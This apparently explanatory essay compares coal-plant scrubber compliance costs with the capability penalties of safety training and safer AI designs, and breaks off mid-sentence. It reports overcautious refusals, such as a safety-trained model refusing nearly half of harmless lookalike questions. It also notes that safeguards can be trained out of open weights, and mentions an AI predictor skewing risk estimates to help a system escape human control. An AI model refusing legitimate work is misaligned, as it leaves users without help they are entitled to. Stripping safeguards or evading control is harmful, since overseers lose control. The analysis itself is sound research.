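# Industrial Compliance Costs and the Capability Penalties of Safer AI Designs

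## Compliance costs, capability penalties and the four differences between them

Regulated industries spend a great deal of money on safety because the law requires it. Power plants clean their exhaust, carmakers crash-test their vehicles, and drug firms run years of trials before they may sell a medicine. These industries have survived the expense, so people who want binding rules for artificial intelligence often cite them to argue that governments could make AI developers pay for safety too.

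In an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the best analogy for AI regulation is "to cars, airplanes, or drugs", and he took the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), highlighted his proposal that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that falls short of high safety standards. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) compared AI with industrial pollution. She wrote that the country does not let corporations dump chemicals in the water and hope that nobody gets hurt, and that Congress should do more to protect people from the most advanced AI models.

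Safety can burden a firm through compliance costs and capability penalties. Older industries mostly face compliance costs, the money a firm spends to meet a safety or environmental rule without making its product worse, as when a carmaker pays for more crash tests. A capability penalty is the loss in what an AI system can do, or the extra computing needed to recover that loss, when a developer chooses a safer design. A developer whose safer model fails more often at its customers' work has a capability penalty, and probably compliance costs too.

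### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the whole extra cost of a safe AI system over an unsafe one the alignment tax, or safety tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what people want of it, and the capability penalty is one part of the tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appears in an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary defines the tax only as lost capability, while LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion happens, also counts developers' time and extra computing. The wider sense is more useful here because it lets us ask which part of the tax a given rule would raise.

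LessWrong's entry describes the two extremes of the tax, and the cases of interest lie between them. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system, since the safe one is just as good. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe AI and none.

Christiano saw two responses to the tax. Companies and governments can pay it, by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is safe, or researchers can reduce it, by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds already in use. The EA Forum's entry on the term divides paying into persuading individual developers and helping groups of them to coordinate. Models of racing between rivals address the coordination problem. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), the post that shared the talk,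 the researcher Rohin Shah described one branch of policy work as improving the ability to pay such technical taxes.

Industrial precedents are mainly evidence about companies paying for compliance. A law that binds a whole industry makes every company pay at once. Whether that approach works for AI depends on what developers would have to give up. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, provides the most useful breakdown, separating development taxes, performance taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

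A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who judge its answers. It is similar to an ordinary compliance cost. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and Leike's self-described rough guess was that its development tax came to 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of developing a larger model.

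A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw trained model and having one that is safe enough to release. OpenAI needed about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, it could produce a decent model within three months because the team reused its code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last, since more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques. A delay resembles a compliance cost in that it leaves the product intact, but if a rival releases something better in the meantime, it also resembles a capability penalty, because the late product is in effect a worse one.

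A performance tax is a capability penalty, meaning how much worse the safer model performs on a task than the original. Leike proposed measuring it in computing. If the safer model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the original, the tax on that task is T%. For example, if the developer always has to run the safer model twice and keep the better answer ("best-of-2"), the tax is 100%.

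Leike's other example contains a mistake. For a developer who needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplied four by 10% and got a 40% tax. But the unsafe model would also have run once on each of those tasks. For every 100 tasks, the safer model makes 90 single runs and 40 runs on the ten hard tasks, 130 in all against 100 for the unsafe model, so the tax is 30%. In general, using best-of-n on a share q of tasks increases computing by q × (n − 1). For best-of-2 on every task, this gives 100%, the same figure Leike gave.

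A larger limitation is that the formula works only if extra computing can recover the lost capability. Best-of-4 helps only if a person or program can tell which of the four answers is best. Some safety measures also remove an ability on purpose. A safety classifier, for instance, is a separate, smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. If it blocks a chemist's legitimate question, asking the main model ten times does not help, so T has no finite value for that chemist.

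The capability penalty can also be negative. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, because a raw model only continues text, whether or not that helps the user. In the company's human evaluations, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the raw model had worked examples in its prompt. This is evidence that safety and usefulness do not always conflict, but it covers only part of what people mean by safety. Leike pointed out that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may carry their own penalty when a model refuses legitimate work. Researchers have since begun to measure the penalties of particular safety measures directly.

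How large a tax a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Leike's extreme case is AI that does alignment research. If the research for each new generation of models cost 1% of what the new model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax for doing it safely would raise that to 11%, which a serious developer could afford. The AI doing the research also has no customers who might switch to a competitor, and in some versions of the case Leike thought even a 100-fold tax might be acceptable.

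More than two and a half years before Leike's post, Daniel Kokotajlo approached the same problem in terms of competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) called a system performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive to the extent that it does not arrive much later. Which of these decides the winner depends on the contest. In one of his scenarios, an AI system passes a threshold and then improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The date matters far more than cost or performance there, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another, AI agents spread through the world economy over decades, and cost and performance decide.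 In a third, rival factions scheme for control of the world, and each wants the cleverest AI advisers it can get at almost any price.

Some researchers have proposed AI systems designed to avoid having a big impact on the world. Kokotajlo suspected that such a system would do badly in the struggle between factions, since an adviser to world leaders is useless if it has no impact, but quite well in the slowly growing economy. He called these judgements "mere hot takes". So a design's capability penalty depends on who the rivals are and what they are competing for, which is one reason why a safety rule that works in a consumer market may fail between armies.

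### A worked example

Suppose a power plant sells electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour and then faces compliance costs equal to 5% of that price. If the owner passes on the full cost, the price rises to $52.50. The electricity is the same, so customers' machines run as they did before. If every plant in the region is under the same rule, customers can't switch to a cheaper supplier.

An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so it can act as well as answer. It works through a task in steps, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones, with little or no human help.

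Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a safety measure lowers that to 98%. A 20-step task succeeds only if every step does, so the agent's success rate on the whole task falls from 82% (0.99²⁰) to 67% (0.98²⁰). A one-point loss per step, which looks smaller than the plant's cost, becomes a 15-point loss on the task, and the failure rate nearly doubles, from 18% to 33%.

Leike's measure puts the two cases on one scale. If the user discovers a failure only at the end and starts over, the average number of runs per finished task is one divided by the success rate. The last column below gives the extra runs the safer agent needs.

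| Steps in the task | Finished at 99% per step | Finished at 98% per step | Extra runs per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 23% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 176% |

With the same safety measure, the agent's penalty is about the size of the plant's compliance cost on a five-step task and about 35 times as large on a 100-step task. The plant's cost stays at 5% however much electricity it sells, whereas the agent's penalty compounds with the length of the task, so it is largest on the long tasks for which people most want agents.

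The calculation is crude because it treats every step as independent and every error as fatal. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, and errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, so the calculation overstates the effect of errors. But starting again does not always undo a mistake. For example, a second run does not recall an email that the agent has sent to the wrong person.

Customers can avoid a capability penalty by switching products, which they cannot do when a compliance cost falls on the whole industry. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because businesses that rent access to a model can easily switch to another. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which was released with cautious safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came out with fewer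 restrictions and won more users. The products differed in several other respects, as Leike conceded, so this is weak evidence that the restrictions drove users away. The mechanism is still plausible, and it has no counterpart in the power plant example.

### Four questions for any precedent

Older industries can teach us about AI even where they differ from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics often dismiss such work because the two technologies differ so much. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, replies that the differences are often instructive, because we learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI, and why. It therefore helps to know which differences to look for.

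Four differences between industrial compliance costs and the capability penalties of safer AI designs matter for safety costs. Each is a matter of degree, so an industrial precedent can resemble AI in one respect and differ greatly in another.

**Can a firm separate the safety cost from the product?** The two are easiest to separate with a chimney filter, which doesn't change the electricity a power plant sells, apart from whatever power the filter uses. They are harder to separate with a safety classifier, which runs outside the main model and leaves it unchanged, but affects users whenever it blocks something harmless. They can't be separated with a non-agentic design, an AI system built to predict or answer rather than pursue goals through its own actions. A customer who wanted an agent to book flights and gets only advice about flights has a different product.

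**Can an outsider inspect it?** An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. Physical products still allow cheating. A defeat device, for example, is hardware or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside official tests. AI is harder to inspect than an engine. Hatz found that the difficulty of verification is a theme throughout the literature on international AI agreements, which attributes it partly to AI being software, being opaque and changing quickly. One of the works in the review, by Mauricio Baker, argues that the problem may be no larger than ones nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments concentrate on things they can see, above all the chips. That would help an inspector learn how much computing a developer has used, but it would be much less help in finding out whether the developer had left a costly safety measure switched on.

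**Can someone evade the rule by copying or editing a file?** A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Someone with the skill and motive can then train away a safety measure inside the model. Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model acquires some of the existing model's abilities, but not necessarily its restraints.

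*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, examines this problem in nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Encryption was the only one of the four without physical assets that a government could control, and the American government tried and failed to stop open-source encryption software from spreading. Vermeer advises being wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb also leaks and cannot be recalled, so efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came to focus on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, which governments can monitor. AI also has a physical component, its chips, but Hatz notes that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear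 parallel and may undermine controls that work through hardware.

**Does the safety measure reduce something of military value?** A less capable AI system might weaken an army much more than a cleaner power plant would. Governments have long written national-security exemptions into safety rules for such cases, giving them the legal power to excuse a facility, product or activity on defence grounds. Vermeer counts AI, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption as dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, and warns against rules that set national security against economic strength, as the encryption controls did. The one technology in his comparison without that label is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when leading scientists called a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. University and industry laboratories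 observed the halt. Four technologies are too few to establish a general rule, and the halt was easier to accept because it was temporary, but the scientists who observed it were also not giving up anything the military wanted.

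## Scrubbers on coal power plants, the ordinary compliance cost

Like the imaginary plant with the 5% compliance cost, real coal plants pay to comply with regulations. Coal contains sulphur, which leaves the boiler as sulphur dioxide. In the atmosphere, the gas forms acid rain and fine particles that damage people's health. A scrubber removes most of the sulphur dioxide before the exhaust leaves the chimney. American power companies began to install scrubbers in the 1970s. *Wet and Dry Scrubbers for Acid Gas Control* (Sorrels, Baynham and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) manual on estimating pollution control costs, reports that about 64% of the country's coal-fired capacity had scrubbers by 2019.

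### How a scrubber works and what it costs

Most scrubbers use limestone and water. The plant grinds the limestone to a fine powder, mixes it with water and pumps the slurry to nozzles in a tall tower. Hot exhaust enters low down and rises through the falling spray. Sulphur dioxide dissolves in the droplets and makes them acidic. The acid then attacks the limestone, which barely dissolves in plain water, and the overall reaction is:

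SO₂ + ½O₂ + CaCO₃ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

The solid product is gypsum, the material in wallboard, and it falls to the bottom of the tower with the used slurry. Many plants blow air into the tank there, because without the extra oxygen much of the product ends up as a soft sludge that is hard to sell. Operators control the process through the slurry's pH, which they usually keep between 5 and 6. When more sulphur dioxide arrives, the pH drops and the system feeds in more limestone. A last stage catches stray droplets before the gas goes up the chimney. Wet scrubbers typically remove 90 to 99% of the sulphur dioxide.

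Sorrels and colleagues estimate the costs for an existing 500-megawatt plant that runs 8,000 hours a year and has to cut its sulphur dioxide by 95%. Building the scrubber costs about $240 million in 2016 dollars (the chapter's totals range from $238 million to $244 million). The annual cost, including repayment of that capital over 30 years, breaks down as follows.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
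| Repaying the capital | 12.5 |
| Waste disposal | 5.1 |
| Maintenance | 3.6 |
| Limestone | 2.9 |
| Electricity | 2.4 |
| Operators | 1.5 |
| Water | 1.3 |
| Wastewater treatment and administration | 0.5 |
| Total | 29.8 |

That comes to $551 for each ton of sulphur dioxide removed. Spread over the 4 million megawatt-hours the plant generates, it is about $7.50 per megawatt-hour, three times the cost in the imaginary example and 15% of the same $50 price. The assumptions are fairly generous. Sorrels and colleagues use a 3.25% interest rate, and at 7% the annual cost would be about $36 million. Roughly 60% of the total is due whether or not the plant runs, so a plant running half as many hours would pay about $12 per megawatt-hour.

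The scrubber also uses some of the plant's own electricity, partly because the fans must work harder to push the exhaust through it. In the EPA's formula, the share of output used is about 1.12% × e^(0.155S), adjusted for the plant's efficiency, where S is the pounds of sulphur dioxide the coal would release per million British thermal units of heat. For the example plant, S is 3 and the scrubber uses 8,470 kilowatts, or 1.7% of output.

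The electricity a scrubber uses is the closest it comes to a capability penalty. Leike's measure, applied to electricity instead of computing, gives a tax of 1.7%, because the plant has to generate that much more to deliver the same amount. The $29.8 million already includes the cost of this extra generation, and customers cannot detect any difference in the electricity they receive.

### What the regulator can see

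In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and set up the acid rain programme, which aimed to cut the country's annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Under this cap-and-trade system, the government gave power plants a limited number of allowances, each good for one ton of emissions. Owners who needed more could buy them from owners who had cut further than they had to. Owners who exceeded their allowances faced a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton.

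The system depended on knowing what each plant emitted. The eCFR's *General operating requirements*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, requires owners to measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the exhaust and the volume of gas flowing out. The monitors must take a reading at least every 15 minutes while the plant burns fuel, except during interruptions such as repair and calibration. Concentration multiplied by flow gives pounds of sulphur dioxide, which the owner records hourly and reports. If a monitor fails, the owner must fill in the missing hours with substitute values under a set procedure. The eCFR's *Purpose and scope* forbids owners to disrupt a monitor to avoid recording emissions and requires them to retest the monitors after adding a scrubber.

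If the owner of the 500-megawatt plant switched the scrubber off for an hour, the monitor's reading would jump from about 710 pounds of sulfur dioxide to 14,250. The owner would save roughly $1,500 on limestone, water, waste disposal and electricity but, without spare allowances to cover the extra 6.8 tons, would be fined about $13,500. The regulator could catch this without visiting the plant or understanding its chemistry. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that compliance was nearly 100%, and they attribute this to the fine and the continuous monitors.

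It also mattered what regulators measured. In the 1970s, national standards limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. Electric utilities met them partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away, so complying with one pollution rule helped create the problem that the next rule had to solve. A monitor inside the chimney measures the gas released, no matter where the wind carries it.

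### Forecast and actual costs

In 1990 the EPA estimated that the acid rain programme would cost $6.1 billion. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) cites two much lower estimates made by outside bodies by 1998. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry organisation, estimated $1.7 billion, and the think tank Resources for the Future estimated $1.1 billion. Both were still estimates, but they drew on actual spending in the programme's first few years. The EPA's forecast was 3.6 to 5.5 times as high as these later figures.

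Much of the saving came from plants that didn't install scrubbers, so it doesn't show that safety rules generally cost less than expected. The first phase of the programme, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units. About 52% of them switched to low-sulphur coal or blended it in, and they achieved 59% of the reduction in emissions. Only 27 units, about 10%, installed scrubbers, and they achieved 28% of the reduction.

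Low-sulphur coal had become cheap for reasons unrelated to acid rain. Congress had deregulated rail freight in 1976 and 1980, and the average cost of shipping coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to rail deregulation and the rest to the programme. Better scrubbers and fuel-mix management also lowered costs.

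The law helped keep costs down by letting plant owners choose how to comply. Chan and colleagues report that trading saved 15 to 90% compared with rules that prescribed a method. The range is wide because researchers compared the programme with different hypothetical alternatives over different periods. A law that required a scrubber on every plant would have cost far more. Some senators wanted more scrubbers because plants that had them could keep burning the high-sulphur coal mined in the senators' states. These senators won bonus allowances for owners who installed scrubbers.

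So the gap between forecast and outcome is good evidence that an industry will find a cheaper way to comply when the rule allows one and a cheap substitute exists. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that leaves only the expensive option. For AI, the equivalent of low-sulphur coal would be a different way of building a model that is safer and about as capable, and nobody can count on finding one in time.

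### Who paid

Electricity customers bore much of the cost because of how states set prices. In 1990 the whole industry was under cost-of-service regulation, in which state regulators set a utility's prices to cover its approved costs. A household that bought 10 megawatt-hours a year from the example plant would have paid about $75 more a year because of the scrubber, and in most places it had no other supplier. Chan and colleagues note, however, that some utilities were unsure whether their state would let them pass on the cost of buying allowances.

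During the 1990s every state held hearings on moving towards competitive electricity markets, as Fell, Lange and Li describe, and some states made the change. *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2010) used this difference between states to test whether guaranteed prices affected what owners were willing to build under a later trading programme for pollutants that cause smog. Deregulated plants were less likely to choose the options that needed the most capital than plants that were publicly owned or still under price regulation, whose owners could expect to get the money back. The programme did not cover sulphur dioxide, so this isn't direct evidence about scrubbers, but the same reasoning applies to a $240 million tower.

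AI developers have no such assurance, since no regulator sets a price that covers their safety spending.

### Whether the cost stays in the device

An accountant can list a scrubber as a separate cost, but it also affects the rest of the plant. The example plant needs 12 more full-time workers. The exhaust is so corrosive that builders use nickel alloys for some of the ducts, and lining an old chimney to withstand it can cost more than building a new one. On a crowded site, the owner may have to move existing equipment. Adding a scrubber to an old plant typically costs about 30% more than including one in a new plant.

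Economists have looked for such wider effects across manufacturing. In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012), Greenstone, List and Syverson measured total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given quantity of labour, equipment and materials. They used nearly 1.2 million plant observations from the Annual Survey of Manufactures for 1972 to 1993. Their comparison relied on the Clean Air Act, which classifies counties separately for each pollutant by whether they meet the national air standard. Plants that emit a pollutant face stricter rules in counties that fail its standard, so similar plants could face different rules depending on their location.

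Among polluting plants that survived, stricter rules were associated with about 2.6% lower productivity. Greenstone and colleagues thought this understated the loss. Surveys measure output partly by its value, so a plant that makes less but charges more can look as productive as before. Plants that closed also drop out of the data, and they may be the ones the rules hurt most. After correcting for both problems, the researchers estimated a loss of 4.8%, or roughly $21 billion a year, equal to 8.8% of manufacturing profits in the period. A 2011 version of their paper had the same 4.8% but a cost of $24.4 billion in 2009 dollars, so the percentage is probably the steadier number to quote. It applies only to polluting plants, but NBER's *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2013), a summary by the research bureau that issued the paper, applies it to manufacturing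 plants generally in counties with the stricter rules.

A 4.8% productivity loss means a plant needs about 5% more labour, equipment and materials to make the same goods. Carbon monoxide rules, however, appeared to raise measured productivity, especially at refineries. Because the study compares one set of counties with another, it misses any cost that fell on plants everywhere. It covers factories, and its data end before the acid rain programme's limits took effect in 1995, so the 4.8% is not an estimate of the cost of scrubbers. Productivity figures also leave out the value of cleaner air. For the acid rain programme, Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, nearly all of them to human health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

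The productivity result weakens the claim that compliance costs are fully separable, because complying used up resources throughout the factory. But customers still got the same goods, and this separation between compliance costs and the product matters most for the comparison with AI. Rules that make the product itself worse, such as limits on how fast a truck can go, are a harder test.

### Why people reach for this example

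Senator Warren's comparison of AI with companies that dump chemicals in the water draws its strength from cases like this one. The scrubber is a large tower beside the boiler, and a monitor records every hour whether it is working. Military bases receive the same electricity with or without it, so the armed forces give up nothing, although a president has excused coal plants from an air rule on national-security grounds.

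A scrubber is also a physical machine at one plant, so an owner who shuts it down or dismantles it does not help other owners remove theirs. When someone trains a safeguard out of an open-weight model, everyone who downloads the altered file gets a model without it.

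## What safer AI designs cost in measured capability

The scrubber in the worked example uses 1.7% of its plant's output. Researchers have looked for a similar figure for AI, mostly by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. Their results range from no loss to a loss of about two-thirds of the model's accuracy, and much of the variation comes from how they did the training.

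### Safety training and exam scores

Most of the measurements concern reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developers make them by training an ordinary language model further on worked problems. This tends to make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer then has to restore the refusals. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reviewed papers published up to June 2025 and concluded that the leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

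Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much that restoration reduces capability. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on the Qwen language model. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes a long chain of reasoning before the response. They tested capability on a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), a set of PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 other maths problems. To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge how many of the answers were harmful.

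| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but less accurate than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to three questions in ten. Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points each on the science exam after DirectRefusal. On one of them, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% without improving safety, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

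The experiment is cruder than what a large developer would do, and Huang and colleagues call it a simplified pipeline. They trained their model only on safety examples in the second stage, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek said that the equivalent stage for its R1 model also refined the model's reasoning. The average is also imprecise, because a third of it comes from the AIME, which has only 30 questions.

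### How much of the loss researchers can recover

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the wording of the training examples contributes to the capability loss. Researchers usually take the reasoning in a safety dataset from another model, so the model being trained has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite each example in its own words. They kept the original wording when a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or commented on the task instead of doing it.

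They tested the rewriting on s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same family, which averaged 57.8% on four exams before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut that to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it to 48.7%, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. The average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% before safety training to 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting avoided 58% of the exam loss from a second dataset, R1-ACT, but only 20% from a third, STAR-1, whose original wording had lowered exam scores less.

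A further test supported their explanation. Accuracy fell as they added more of the original examples and rose as they replaced a larger share with rewritten ones. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. If that holds for other models, much of a 1,000-example training set may reduce accuracy without adding safety.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, their method calculates one direction that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety step that goes against reasoning. For example, if reasoning improves towards the east and the safety step goes three paces west and four north, the method takes only the four paces north. For very small steps, this cannot reduce reasoning ability.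 Real steps are larger, so Sun and colleagues could prove only an upper limit on the loss.

The average score across five exams in mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. Their average safety scores rose from 31 to 83, from 44 to 93 and from 66 to 94, respectively. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report one general-knowledge exam, on which accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

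Leike's measure puts these results on a common scale, assuming as before that the user repeats a failed run until one succeeds.

| Safety training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra runs per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 32.5% | 95% |
| SafeChain, s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 56.3% | 13% |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 18.5% | 212% |
| DirectRefusal rewritten, s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 48.7% | 19% |
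| SAVeR², 7-billion DeepSeek model | 65.5% | 64.8% | 1% |

These figures are probably too low, since a model that misses a question once is likely to miss it again. The fall from 212% to 1% is not entirely due to better methods, because the models and exams also differ. STAR-1, which both later studies tested, lowered scores by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment and by 4 points in Sun and colleagues'.

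Exams also don't measure refusals of legitimate requests. Sun and colleagues tested harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, like a programmer's question about killing a computer process. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% after it. Further training on harmless lookalikes reduced this to 22.3%. The safety scores published beside the exam results match the version without that further training, so the 1% in the table seems to belong to a model that refuses almost half of these questions. The model would refuse far fewer ordinary questions. Still, someone whose legitimate question is refused gains little by asking it again, like the chemist whom a safety classifier blocks.

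### When safety training helps

InstructGPT's popularity with customers suggests that some safety training makes a model more useful. Exam results are weaker evidence for this. SafeChain's developers reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs. Sun and colleagues' method produced gains at two model sizes, but it also trains the model on maths and coding problems, and that practice may explain the gains. At 14 billion parameters, the whole gain comes from one more correct AIME answer, 21 out of 30 instead of 20. I think these results are good evidence that careful training can bring the exam penalty close to zero, but they do little to show that safety training improves reasoning.

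### Will larger models pay less?

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of which penalties will fade as models grow. While a model processes text, it holds its current state as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Young assumes that each concept or skill corresponds to a direction in that space. Researchers have found fair evidence of this for simple concepts such as refusal. In this theory, safety training moves the state a limited distance in the safety direction, and part of that movement changes each skill unless the skill's direction is at right angles to the safety direction.

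Young defines the tax rate for one skill as the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. To leave the skill unchanged, a trainer has to give up the overlapping part of the movement, which leaves √(1 − tax rate) of the possible safety gain. At 90 degrees the trainer keeps all of the gain. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25 and the trainer keeps 87%, and at 30 degrees the rate is 0.75 and the trainer keeps half.

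In the theory, the overlap has two causes, one of which is the subject matter. Persuasive and manipulative writing both require modeling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections, and advanced chemistry includes the knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds. Young expects this overlap to persist at any model size because it comes from the tasks themselves.

The other cause is crowding. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts cannot all be at right angles. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*d*. A hundred unrelated skills would add about 100/*d* to the tax rate, which is 2.4% with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% with 8,192. This part of the rate is smaller in larger models unless the number of skills grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

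Young proposes measuring the overlap for each skill in a family of models of increasing size, but did not run this test. Crowding was the cause if the overlap keeps shrinking as the models grow, but if it levels off, the conflict comes from the task itself.

The rate in the formula is a square, so it is the same whether safety and a skill point in the same direction or opposite ones. Young treats an angle near zero as the hard case, yet by Young's own equation a push towards safety at zero degrees raises the skill by the same amount. The rate shows how entangled the two are, but a researcher would also need the sign to know whether the skill gains or suffers. The theory also covers only small changes and average inputs, so it does not apply to people deliberately trying to break the safeguards.

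Young's equations describe the best trade-off that any training could achieve. Xie and colleagues recovered accuracy by rewording examples, with no loss of safety, so that accuracy was not part of the trade-off. A measured penalty can therefore combine avoidable loss from poor training methods, crowding that may fade as models grow, and a conflict in the subject matter that neither better methods nor bigger models would remove. When the subject matter creates the conflict, a developer who wants safety has to withhold some of the ability, for example by removing material from the training data.

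### Scientist AI, a design that only predicts

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to replace the basic design of today's models, which safety training does not change. It divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. Its proposed Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. Today's models learn by imitating people and then by earning approval for their answers, and LawZero worries that either step could give them goals nobody intended.

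*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three stages. The first prepares the data. If a web page contains the claim that a drug cures a disease, the system records that the claim appears there and leaves open whether it is true. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as facts. The system then learns to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and the truth of a claim is one possible explanation.

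The second stage is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from given starting assumptions and data. For hard questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, similar to the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor averages over them.

In the third stage, ordinary code that people can audit decides whether to release an answer. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

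The design depends on a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, under which training may never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor may forecast that publishing a pessimistic estimate of a bank's health would start a run on the bank, but training doesn't favour estimates for starting or preventing runs. The rule excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for achieving results in the world, which is a common way to make agents.

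### The argument that accuracy and safety go together

The nonprofit LawZero claims in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". It reasons that a perfectly accurate Predictor would report its honest probabilities, including the probability that an answer will cause harm, so the danger lies in the imperfect Predictors that training passes through. To help bring about a serious harm, such as a system's escape from human control, an imperfect Predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly, each time in the way that keeps the harmful plan going. LawZero argues that very few possible errors fit that pattern and that training does not favor them. Training for accuracy also removes such errors, which makes the Predictor safer.

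Bengio and colleagues turn this into a bound:

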